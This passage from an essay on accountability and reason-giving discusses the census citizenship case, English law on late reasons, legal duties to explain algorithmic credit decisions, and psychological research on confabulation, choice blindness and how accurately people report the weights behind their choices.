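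This gives officials a good reason to write down their explanations. An official who records a sensible explanation at the time is almost safe from questioning, while one who records nothing may have to testify. But the protection is just as useful to an official whose recorded explanation is false, and the Supreme Court had to decide how to handle such a case in 2019.

### The census question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. The census determines how many House seats each state gets and how the government distributes a great deal of money. Ross said that the Department of Justice had requested the question because it needed better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States, cities and campaigners sued because they feared that households with noncitizens would not return the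 form.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the justices first considered whether the evidence could support Ross's decision. The Census Bureau had advised him to use existing government records instead of asking about citizenship. It would then have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people missing from the records. Ross preferred to ask the question and use records to fill the gaps, which would have left about 13.8 million people to estimate. The Bureau also predicted that asking the question would reduce response rates among noncitizen households by 5.1%, but it couldn't rule out other explanations for the pattern behind this figure.

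The Court held that Ross had weighed the evidence and reached a reasonable conclusion, and that the choice was his even if the Bureau's plan might have been better. On Babic and colleagues' view, the justices could have stopped there, because they had a decision and good reasons for it.

They then examined how Ross had reached it. Soon after the lawsuit began, Ross had filed a second memo disclosing that he had been considering the question for some time and that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers argued that the government must be holding back other papers, and the two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record.

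The Supreme Court pieced together a different story from these pages. Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about the Voting Rights Act. His policy director didn't know why he wanted it, but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". The director approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office within the Justice Department, neither of which enforces the Act, without success. Ross's staff then came up with the idea that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division might want the data to enforce the Act.

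The Civil Rights Division expressed no interest until Ross contacted the Attorney General directly. The letter the Justice Department eventually sent in December 2017 drew heavily on contributions from Ross's staff and advisers. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined, which was odd if it needed the data.

The justices saw nothing wrong with much of this. New ministers often arrive with a policy in mind and ask their lawyers to find a legal basis for it. Agencies also have unstated political reasons, and a court can't reject the stated reason merely because there were others. But the Voting Rights Act was the only reason Ross gave, and it "seems to have been contrived". The Court concluded that accepting such a reason would make its review an empty ritual, and it sent the decision back to Ross's department.

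The justices never learned why Ross wanted the question. The trial judge had concluded only that his reasons were unknown and had nothing to do with the Voting Rights Act. Enough letters and dates that don't fit a stated reason may therefore let a court show that it is false, even without a confession or a rival explanation. Rosa could use the same method on Martin. If his file showed that he rejected her on Monday and first opened her debt figures on Tuesday, she would know that he hadn't based the decision on her debts, but she still wouldn't know his actual reason.

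The Court also stressed that it was not holding the decision invalid in substance. Ross could have tried again with a different reason, as the Securities and Exchange Commission had in the 1940s. Five days after the ruling, the Justice Department announced that the census form would not include the question, according to a Legal Sidebar (2019) by the Congressional Research Service.

Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, dissented from this part of the ruling. He wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that courts would face endless arguments over evidence, because opponents of a policy can nearly always allege a hidden motive. Justice Alito went further and denied that judges have any authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real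 reasons" (quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*).

Thomas's worry is serious, but the majority's exception is too narrow to cause the flood of challenges he predicted. The majority said that so extensive a record is rare in a case like this, and should be. The challengers won because Ross's staff had left many messages and because the government had first submitted an incomplete file. The Court's check on sincerity would probably have missed the same invented reason if Ross had put less in writing, or had thought of the Voting Rights Act in his first week.

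### Late reasons in England

English courts also distrust reasons given late, and sometimes refuse to consider them even when they may well be true. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995). A man who had moved to London from Greece applied to Westminster council for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his story and got no reply. It then refused his application on the ground that he had made himself homeless intentionally, and gave him its reasons in a letter, as the law required.

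After Ermakov challenged the refusal, the council's officer said in a sworn statement that the true reasons were different from those in the letter, and that the main one was that Ermakov still had somewhere to live in Greece. The Court of Appeal refused to admit the statement and held that Ermakov was entitled to have the decision quashed. An authority may clarify its stated reasons, and in exceptional cases correct or add to them, but it can't replace them with wholly different ones.

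The officer may have been telling the truth. If so, the court rejected an accurate account and judged the council on an inaccurate one. *Local Government Lawyer*, a trade publication, describes a later planning case that shows this more clearly. A parish council challenged a planning committee's approval of a proposal, relying on the committee's official reasons. The authority replied that those reasons were wrong, since everyone at the meeting had known that the proposal broke a policy of allowing "no more than about 12". The trial judge believed the authority, but the Court of Appeal held that the official record of the decision must prevail over evidence of what happened at the meeting.

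Rosa would find this strange if she only wanted the truth about Martin. But suppose his letter cited her debts, and she spent two months paying them down and gathering evidence of her income. If he then tells a court that his real concern was the age of her van's engine, he has wasted her time even if he is sincere, and she can't know whether he will change his mind again. The English rule makes the authority bear the consequences of its own bad letter. It also removes the temptation to send a vague or careless letter and find proper reasons only if somebody sues.

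In both countries, then, the law mainly protects a public record. Officials must commit to reasons that other people can read and challenge, and courts judge the decision on those reasons. Courts investigate whether the reasons are real only when something in the file has already made them suspicious. This partly supports the claim that accountability requires giving one's real reasons. Judges say they want genuine reasons, and the ruling in the census case depends on that demand, but in ordinary cases they accept good reasons given on time.

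### Explaining a computer's decision

When a computer makes the decision, a court has no private thoughts to protect, so some of the legal duties are stricter about accuracy. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017) found that what American law requires of people who must explain themselves varies greatly between areas, but the content of a useful explanation varies much less. It should show an observer whether a particular fact affected the outcome, and how much.

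On their account, a legal explanation answers at least one of three questions: what were the main factors, would changing one of them have changed the result, and why did two similar cases come out differently? Martin could answer all of these without describing what went through his head, and somebody could answer them about a computer program just by testing it on different applications. Doshi-Velez and Kortz therefore thought AI systems could usually provide the explanations the law requires from people, though sometimes at considerable expense.

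They also explain why the law doesn't demand reasons for every decision. People generally have to explain a decision only if it affects someone else, finding a mistake would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one. A casino can't demand to know why a gambler bet on red. When the law makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a badly designed product regardless of fault, nobody needs to know why the designers chose that design.

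Credit is one area where American law demands a decision-maker's actual reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If Martin refuses Rosa because of her address but writes to her about her debts, his bank breaks this rule even if her debts would have justified the refusal. The lender also can't leave out any of its main reasons. However, it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so she may not understand the refusal even if the letter is accurate.

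In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, said that this duty applies in full to lenders who use complex algorithms. A lender can't omit specific reasons on the grounds that it doesn't understand its own model well enough to give them. The Bureau's guidance can change with its leadership, but only Congress can repeal the duty to give specific reasons, because it is in the Act.

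A lender can meet this duty only as well as it can find out what its model did. If a bank uses a tool such as LIME, its letter may list factors that mattered in LIME's simplified model but hardly at all in the bank's own. An honest bank could send thousands of inaccurate letters this way without knowing it. Babic and colleagues' criticism of these tools therefore raises a legal problem for lenders as well as a philosophical one.

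European law has moved in a similar direction. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The customer asked the firm that ran the check how it had used their personal data. The EU's Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The ruling binds national courts across the EU.

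The judges ruled that a firm can't comply by giving the customer only a mathematical formula or a description of every step, since most people would understand neither. They suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the firm says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

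Philosophers call this kind of explanation counterfactual, because it describes what would have happened if the facts had been different. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk is wary of such explanations, at least from governments. Her example is a parent whom a child protection algorithm has classed as a risk. Officials might tell the parent that moving house or getting mental health treatment would change the result. The parent can now do something to keep the child, but cannot ask why a new house should matter and can hardly refuse. So the explanation also gives the state more power over how the parent lives.

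Pamuk would rather have governments publicly justify the whole system, including who benefits from it and who bears its burdens. That would help voters, but it doesn't replace what the phone customer asked for. A person who lost a cheap phone contract because of one wrong database entry mainly needs to find that entry. Pamuk's objection is much stronger where the decision concerns someone's children and there is no other provider to go to.

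Often a computer only advises and a person decides, as with Martin and his bank's traffic lights. Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers this arrangement. It gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess job applicants or people's credit. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must think that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. If Rosa were borrowing in her own name in the EU, Martin would have to mention the red light on his screen, not only her debts.

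Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 depends on the same list of high-risk uses, so a delay to those rules makes it uncertain how useful the new right would be to people in the meantime.

These duties help little when officials refuse to give details. In March 2025 the US State Department announced a policy called "Catch and Revoke", under which an AI tool searches foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. Pamuk notes that the department had reportedly revoked 1,400 visas within a month and a half. It first justified the revocations by citing a 1952 immigration law, then cited only a criminal-records check. It didn't show students the evidence against them or explain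 how it was using the tool. The Chenery rule was meant to stop officials from changing their reasons, but a student who has never received a proper reason will find it hard to show that it has changed.

Officials can also use AI to write their reasons. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools. The order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law, and Wingate soon replaced it. In a letter that Senator Chuck Grassley released in October, Wingate said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that it had gone out before the usual checks.

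Wingate may well have made up his own mind and left only the writing to his clerk. In that case the software produced a plausible account of a decision it had no part in. This is close to what the reader of Andy Masley's blog feared from machines, except that a human judge signed the account. The state's lawyers noticed the errors because they could compare the order with the law and the case file. If the draft had quoted everything correctly, they would have found no errors, and under Frankfurter's rule they could not have questioned the judge about how he came to write the order.

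### Do people decide better when they have to give reasons?

A duty to give reasons might be worth having even if nobody reads them. In an English housing case, *Regina v London Borough of Islington, ex parte Hinds* (1995), Louis Blom-Cooper QC described giving reasons as "a self-disciplining exercise". The idea is that Martin will look harder at Rosa's application if he knows he must write to her about it, and may drop a reason he would be ashamed to put in the letter. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea, and their results depend heavily on when people have to commit themselves.

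In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen studied one way a decent-looking reason can hide a bias. They asked people to assess applicants for police chief. Some applicants were streetwise but had little formal education, and others were well educated but less streetwise. The researchers varied whether a man or a woman had each set of strengths. Participants changed their view of what the job required to favour whichever strengths the man had, though they didn't think the men had better qualifications than the women. For a post as a professor of women's studies, the bias favoured women.

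In a further experiment, Uhlmann and Cohen had some participants decide which qualities mattered before they learned whether the applicant was a man or a woman. The discrimination disappeared. The participants were volunteers judging invented applicants, so the effect might be weaker in a real police force, where people know the candidates and can argue about how to apply the criteria. Fixing the criteria early also doesn't correct criteria that are unfair to begin with. Still, the experiment shows a problem that giving reasons would not reveal on its own. A participant who said "I chose him because he has the education" could be sincere, and even right that education decided the choice, without realising that they had given education so much weight only because the man had it.

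This is an argument for Martin's bank to set a limit on debt before anyone reads an application. If the limit is 40% of income for everybody, he can't treat debts as decisive for applicants from Rosa's part of town and as a minor concern for others without breaking the rule in a way his manager could see.

Philip Tetlock tested whether it matters when people learn that they must justify a decision. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), he had people read the evidence in a murder case, some starting with the evidence against the defendant and others with the evidence in his favour. He told some of them before they started that they would have to justify their verdict, told others only after they had read everything, and never told the rest. Those told afterwards and those never told tended to give too much weight to whatever they had read first, but those told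 beforehand did not.

Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger followed this up in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability* (1989). They asked people for their opinions on controversial political issues. Some expected to defend their opinions to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to someone whose views they didn't know. Others expected to remain anonymous. The researchers also varied whether people wrote down their thoughts before or after committing to an opinion.

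When people had to give reasons for their opinions, those who knew what their listener believed tended to move their own opinion towards it. Those who didn't know, and hadn't yet committed themselves, thought in a more complex way and considered objections to their own view. People who had already committed themselves spent most of their effort defending what they had said.

This fits the census case closely. According to the trial judge, Ross had made up his mind long before the Justice Department's request. That left his staff to defend a fixed position, and they knew roughly what judges would want to hear. They also knew from the start that a court might ask for reasons, which on a simple reading of Tetlock's murder experiment should have made them more careful. Instead, the legal duty to give reasons led them to search for a good one, and it may have had no effect on the decision.

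In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international criminal tribunal and write down their reasons. Legally irrelevant facts about the defendant affected the judges' decisions, while a weak precedent had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy, but none mentioned those facts about the defendant. The experiment shows that writing reasons isn't enough to remove a bias, even for people who do it for a living. Because every judge had to write reasons, we can't tell whether they would have been more biased without that duty.

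Reasons also take time to write. Doshi-Velez and Kortz give the example of doctors, who would make fewer mistakes if they explained every diagnosis to a colleague, but would also see fewer patients. Hospitals therefore ask newly qualified doctors to explain their decisions to senior ones, but mostly don't ask this of experienced doctors. The newly qualified doctor may also gain more from the conversation, because it happens while the patient's treatment can still be changed.

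The experiments suggest that Martin's bank should do something similar if it wants better decisions as well as better letters. It could have him write down what matters in a loan before he sees who is applying, and have him discuss a difficult file with a colleague whose opinion he doesn't already know before deciding. Rosa asks him why after he has made up his mind, so her question will probably make him defend his refusal instead of reconsidering it, though it may still get her a reason that she can hold the bank to.

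## How accurately can people say why they acted?

Suppose Martin wants to tell Rosa the truth about why he refused her. He can do so only if he knows his reasons, and many psychologists doubt that people have this kind of self-knowledge. Someone who sincerely gives a false account of their reasons is confabulating. If Martin confabulates, Rosa will find no sign that he is lying, because he believes what he tells her.

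The best-known evidence is nearly fifty years old, and psychologists still argue about what it proves. In newer experiments that measure how often people get their reasons right, people do better than most experts expected, though in much easier conditions than Martin's.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment disguised as a consumer survey. They laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the far-right pair over the far-left pair by almost four to one. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a "worried glance at the interviewer".

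In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but hardly anyone mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Those things were presumably just as true for students who hadn't learned the pair, so they probably don't explain the difference.

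Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their actions, they usually think of what would normally cause someone to act that way and pick a plausible cause, rather than recalling what went on in their minds. For example, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that no one he strongly disliked had come.

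If this is right, a stranger should be able to explain our judgements about as well as we can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read an application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants made four judgements about her, including how intelligent she was and how much they liked her, then said how each detail had affected each judgement. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect someone's judgements.

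The researchers compared both sets of answers with the details' real effects using a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 when they are unrelated. For intelligence, the correlation with the real effects was 0.94 for the participants' reports and 0.98 for the strangers' guesses. For liking, the participants' correlation was −0.31, meaning that their reports tended to be higher where the real effects were lower, and the strangers did about as badly.

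The reports about intelligence were accurate, but there is no sign that they were grounded. People already know that good academic results make a person seem clever. Nisbett and Wilson thought that professionals such as stockbrokers could likewise say, to some extent, which factors they relied on because their training had taught them which to use. Martin's bank has taught him that debts matter, so he will usually be right when he cites an applicant's debts. But he could give the same answer after refusing someone because of her address.

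### What the shoppers could have known

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also accepted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made the more damaging criticism, in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), that participants lacked the information they needed to answer correctly. A shopper who saw one arrangement of stockings once would have to know what dozens of other shoppers chose to learn that position mattered, and only the researchers knew that. Smith and Miller also reanalysed the data on the job applicant with different statistics and found evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced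 them.

Ben Newell and David Shanks add in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014) that the position of the stockings may have affected shoppers' choices only indirectly. If shoppers looked from left to right and kept the latest pair unless an earlier one was better, they would often choose the last pair. A shopper who did this would be right to say that she compared the pairs for quality. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptics who cite the stockings are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

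These replies support the view that the shopper was honest and partly understood her own choice, but they are less help to Rosa. Martin may be right that he refused her application because it struck him as risky. She wants to know whether it would have struck him as risky if she had lived somewhere else. He is as badly placed to answer that as the shopper was, because he has seen her application with only one address on it.

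### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Some patients with severe epilepsy have had surgery to cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. If such a patient looks straight ahead and a picture flashes on the left, the information reaches only the right half of the brain, which in most people can't produce speech.

In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux worked with a teenage patient known as P.S. They flashed a chicken's claw on his right and a snowy scene on his left, then had him point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half of the brain controls, pointed to a shovel. When they asked him why, he readily said that the claw went with the chicken, and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". He didn't seem to be guessing. The snow explains the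 shovel, but no information about the snow had reached the part of his brain that produced the answer.

Very few people have had this operation, and it cut the connection that might have let P.S. answer correctly. His case shows that a person can give a fluent and sincere explanation with no access to the real cause, but not how often people with intact brains do so.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to test whether healthy people would do something similar. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then slid that photograph across the table and sometimes asked why the participant had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

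The 120 participants spotted only 46 of the 354 switched photographs (13%) at the time. Counting every photograph they later picked out as suspicious raises the figure to 26% at most. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Before revealing the trick, the researchers described it as a hypothetical experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing, and 84% of them said they would have caught it.

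Most participants then explained why they had chosen the face in front of them. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the wrong face, such as praising a woman's dark hair after picking a blonde. Others mentioned their original reason, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn-looking person. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been switched found the explanations of real and switched choices equally confident, detailed and emotional.

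Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness, and mention a radical reading on which people normally invent their reasons and truthful reports are the exception. The experiment doesn't support that reading, since a remembered reason and an invented one can sound the same. But it means Rosa learns very little from how sure Martin sounds or how much detail he gives.

The effect extends beyond choices between attractive faces to line-up identifications. *This is the person you selected* (2014) describes a field study in which pedestrians picked someone out of a line-up, and the researchers later presented a different person as their choice. At the time, 68.3% of the pedestrians didn't report the change, and 39.8% still hadn't noticed it by the end. Witnesses in criminal cases also pick people out of line-ups, and courts later ask them to stand by their choices.

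### Did they really not notice?

Participants might have noticed that the photograph was wrong but said nothing. When an experimenter hands over a picture and politely asks about it, many people would rather play along than accuse the experimenter of cheating.

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues measured people's pupils, which widen when something surprises them. Across two experiments, 64 people chose between pictures on a screen, and the computer sometimes showed them the one they had rejected. Their pupils widened more after switched pictures than after correct ones, even when they did not report the switch. Once the researchers explained the trick, participants could also identify switches they had noticed but not mentioned.

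A wider pupil doesn't prove that a person consciously knew what was wrong, and some analyses of particular kinds of trial included only a dozen or so people. Still, enough participants later admitted noticing the switch to show that Johansson and colleagues' method can exaggerate how blind people are to their own choices. This is more encouraging for introspection than for accountability, because participants who noticed the switch and explained the choice anyway knowingly gave reasons for something they hadn't chosen, rather than confabulating. They did so merely to avoid an awkward moment, and Martin has much more at stake when a customer threatens to complain.

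Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether people could do better with help. They repeated the card trick, again with three switches in 15 rounds. For two of the switches, they asked for reasons in the usual way, and participants did about as badly as before. For the other, they gave the participant the photograph face down and first conducted an "elicitation interview".

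The interviewer avoids asking "why?" because it invites justifications. She asks the person to recall the moment of choosing and describe what they were seeing, hearing and feeling. If they drift into general remarks about the kind of face they like, she brings them back to this particular face. She also watches for signs that they are reliving the moment, such as slower speech and an unfocused gaze. After these interviews, participants detected 80% of the switches.

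That is a huge improvement, but it may be in something other than self-knowledge. Someone who has recalled a face at length and in detail will more easily notice that the next face is different, even if she doesn't know why she liked the first one. Petitmengin and colleagues take their result as evidence that people can learn to access their decision processes. To confirm this, we would need to compare the reasons people gave in the interviews with what actually attracted them, and detecting a switch doesn't do that.

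The interview may still be worth copying in practice. Martin's manager will probably learn more by asking what he looked at first in Rosa's file, and what he thought when he saw it, than by asking him to justify the refusal. She should also ask him the same afternoon.

### Jurors and bail

Few people mind admitting that they like a smile, but people have more to lose when their real reason for a decision might be racist, as it might be in some of the most important decisions.

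American lawyers can reject a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. Since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), they may not do so because of race, and if the other side objects, a lawyer has to offer a race-neutral reason. Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, asked college students, law students and practising lawyers to imagine that they were prosecuting a Black defendant and could reject one of two potential jurors. The first knew about cases of police misconduct, and the second was sceptical of statistics, so a prosecutor had some reason to avoid either. For some participants the first juror was Black and the second was white, and for the others the races were reversed.

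When the first juror was Black, 77% of participants rejected him, compared with 53% when he was white. Yet they rarely mentioned race, and according to *Negotiating peremptory challenges*, 96% gave either the police misconduct or the scepticism about statistics as their most important reason. They seem to have treated whichever fault the Black juror had as the more serious one, much as Uhlmann and Cohen's participants adjusted their idea of a good police chief to suit the male candidate.

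A judge would struggle to catch this. Race must have changed the decision for at least 24 in every 100 participants, but 53 in 100 rejected the first juror even when he was white. Most of those who cited police misconduct may therefore have been telling the truth, and a judge couldn't tell from any single answer which ones weren't. We also can't tell whether the rest were lying or confabulating, though the effect on the rejected juror is the same.

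For *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), Mandeep Dhami had observers record 342 bail hearings at two London courts. Magistrates at these hearings decide whether defendants can go free until trial, and on what conditions. They are supposed to consider matters such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community, and they tend to describe the job as carefully balancing everything they know about the case.

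At one court, Dhami could predict 92% of the decisions with a simple rule. It predicted that the magistrates would impose conditions or refuse bail if the prosecution had opposed bail or asked for conditions, or if an earlier court or the police had imposed conditions or kept the defendant in custody. Otherwise, it predicted that they would release the defendant unconditionally. A similar rule predicted 85% of the decisions at the other court, and neither rule involved weighing factors against each other.

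This doesn't quite prove that the magistrates were wrong about themselves. Prosecutors and police officers also consider how serious an offence is, so magistrates who weighed everything carefully might often agree with the prosecution. Dhami also compared the rules with the magistrates' decisions, not with each bench's explanation of its decision. But if careful weighing made much difference, we would expect magistrates to disagree with the prosecution more often than they did. When a court tells a defendant that it has considered all the circumstances, it may be describing how bail decisions ought to be made rather than how it made this one.

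### Measuring what people weigh

Most of these experiments test whether people notice a single influence that the researchers have hidden or that people would be embarrassed to admit. A person could fail all of them and still know that she cares more about rent than about the view when choosing an apartment. To find out how well people know their reasons for ordinary choices, researchers need to measure what influenced a choice and compare it with what the person says influenced it.

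Researchers study this with attribute weights, which are how much each feature of the options, such as rent or size, counts in someone's choices. Suppose Elena is looking for a flat. Researchers show her a hundred pairs of flats, each described by its size, light, quiet and rent on a scale from 0 to 1, and she picks one from each pair. If she keeps choosing the brighter flat even when it is noisier, light must matter more to her than quiet.

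To put numbers on this, the researchers assume that she gives each flat a score by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results, and that she usually picks the flat with the higher score. A computer then searches for the weights that would make her hundred choices most likely. Finally, the researchers ask Elena how much each feature counted, and work out the correlation between her answers and the weights they inferred. (Others have since used the same method on language models.) Her results might look like this:

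| Feature | Weight in her choices | Weight she reports |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Light | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Quiet | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Rent | −0.7 | −0.8 |

Rent has a negative weight because a higher rent makes a flat less attractive. To calculate the correlation, we first subtract each column's average (0.15 and 0.075) from the numbers in it. Multiplying the results row by row and adding the products gives 1.145. Squaring the adjusted numbers and adding them up within each column gives 1.21 and 1.2075. We multiply these two totals and take the square root, which is about 1.209. Dividing 1.145 by 1.209 gives a correlation of about 0.95.

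That is close to perfect, but Elena has swapped light and quiet. She might compare two flats of the same size and rent, one scoring 0.9 for light and 0.2 for quiet, and the other 0.3 for light and 0.9 for quiet. With her actual weights, light and quiet add 0.38 to the first flat's score and 0.21 to the second's, so she takes the bright, noisy one. With her reported weights, they would add 0.15 and 0.30, and she would take the quiet one.

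If Elena's partner, who sleeps badly, complains that she ignored the noise, she will sincerely reply that she cared about quiet more than light. She is right about how much size and rent mattered to her, which produce most of the high correlation, but their argument is about noise.

### Better than the experts expected

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, applied this method to 1,144 Americans in five studies. In three of the studies, people made 100 choices between two options, each with nine features, and then reported how they had chosen. Two of these studies used imaginary rental homes. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Everyone had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not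 that they would have to describe it.

Earlier researchers had usually assumed that everybody scores options the way Elena does. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of people did. The rest took shortcuts. Some decided on a single feature and ignored everything else, some treated all the features they cared about as equally important, and some noted which option was better on each feature but not by how much. A person can combine some of these shortcuts, which makes six possible methods. The researchers tested whether their analysis could tell the methods apart by running it on simulated choosers whose methods they had set, and it identified the right shortcuts more than 80% of the time.

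People knew a lot about how much each feature had influenced their choices. The average correlation between the weights they reported and those shown by their choices was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes relied on one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding people who did this lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about their method of choosing. In the three studies, 35%, 36% and 47% identified it fully correctly, compared with the one in six expected from guessing.

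Nisbett and Wilson would say that people had worked out their weights from general knowledge or by remembering what they picked, and these figures don't rule that out. Morris and colleagues therefore used the two remaining studies to look for privileged access, meaning information about one's own processes that an outsider who sees the same inputs and behaviour lacks. They paired each new participant, as an observer, with someone from an earlier study. The observer watched all of that person's choices and then tried to say what had influenced them. Observers received a bonus that grew with accuracy, but the original choosers had not.

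The choosers still did better than the observers, with average correlations of about 0.80 for homes and 0.57 for films, against 0.63 and 0.32 for the observers. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed this comparison as the test of whether people are aware of what influences them, and the choosers passed it.

The choosers may have used other private information to explain their choices. A woman who has always hated small rooms can guess that size mattered to her without observing her own mind. Morris and colleagues accept that they can't exclude this, but two of their findings count against it. People with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate about themselves, and observers who resembled their chooser in characteristics such as age and background weren't more accurate about the chooser.

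Finally, the researchers described the experiment on homes to 147 people who study decision-making and asked them to predict the results. On average, these experts expected a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. Senior academics were the least accurate, with an average of 0.32. The experts had therefore underestimated how well people know what they care about. They were almost exactly right about how poorly people know the method they use to choose, predicting that 36% would be fully correct.

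### How far this helps Martin

Morris and colleagues' participants had little at stake. They read the features off a table, so they had seen the name of anything that could influence them, and they answered questions as soon as they had finished. None of the features was shameful, so a person had no motive to lie about caring about kitchens, for example. But Morris and colleagues note that people may prefer to stay ignorant of a social bias or to keep it to themselves.

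The method also measures only how someone usually decides. It needs about a hundred choices to estimate a person's weights, and it assumes those weights stay the same throughout. Martin could describe his usual practice with a correlation of 0.9 and still be wrong about his reasons in Rosa's case, if hers was the one application he read in a bad mood. People who demand an explanation are often asking about an unusual decision.

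Participants' accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. The researchers gave them tests and questionnaires, including one about how much insight they thought they had into themselves, but none reliably predicted who would be accurate. A person's claim to know their own mind, even if sincere, is therefore no reason to give their account extra weight.

Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that some of these differences could come from attention. The title refers to an experiment in which people concentrating on a ball game failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through it. Morris thinks that we may overlook steps in our own thinking for the same reason, and that we could report some of them if we paid attention to them as they happened. Therapists make a similar assumption when they train depressed patients to catch automatic thoughts that the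 patients had barely noticed. Morris describes the existing evidence as circumstantial. If the idea is right, Martin would explain his decisions more accurately by paying attention to how he makes them at the time.

### Memory after a crash

A driver who hits a cat has had no chance to prepare. She decided in a second or two, while focused on the road rather than her own thoughts, and people question her after she has had a shock.

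People may forget some of the information behind a decision before anyone asks about it. Chloe Robbins and colleagues (2019) found in a driving simulator that drivers at a junction sometimes couldn't report an approaching vehicle moments after looking straight at it. They called this the "saw but forgot" error, and a driver who makes it will honestly say that the road was clear.

Stress can also leave people unable to remember what they did. Alexis Artwohl (2002) surveyed 157 American police officers who had been in shootings. Just over half said they had no memory of part of the event, and 46% couldn't remember some of their own actions. About three-quarters said they had acted on "automatic pilot", with little or no conscious thought. The survey relies on officers' own descriptions, which is a weakness in a study of unreliable memory, but people seldom invent gaps in their recollection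 of something they will have to justify. An officer who acted without conscious thought may have no reasons to recall, even though investigators will ask for them.

Other people's questions then help to fill gaps in memory. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer (1974), 150 students watched a film of a car crash. The researchers asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with "hit" instead. A week later, they asked the students whether there had been any broken glass. There hadn't, but 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed" remembered some, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit". Nisbett and Wilson expected delay to have a similar effect on the reasons people give. They thought that as people forget what was in front of them, they rely more on their ideas about what usually causes such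 behaviour, and their explanations become more stereotyped.

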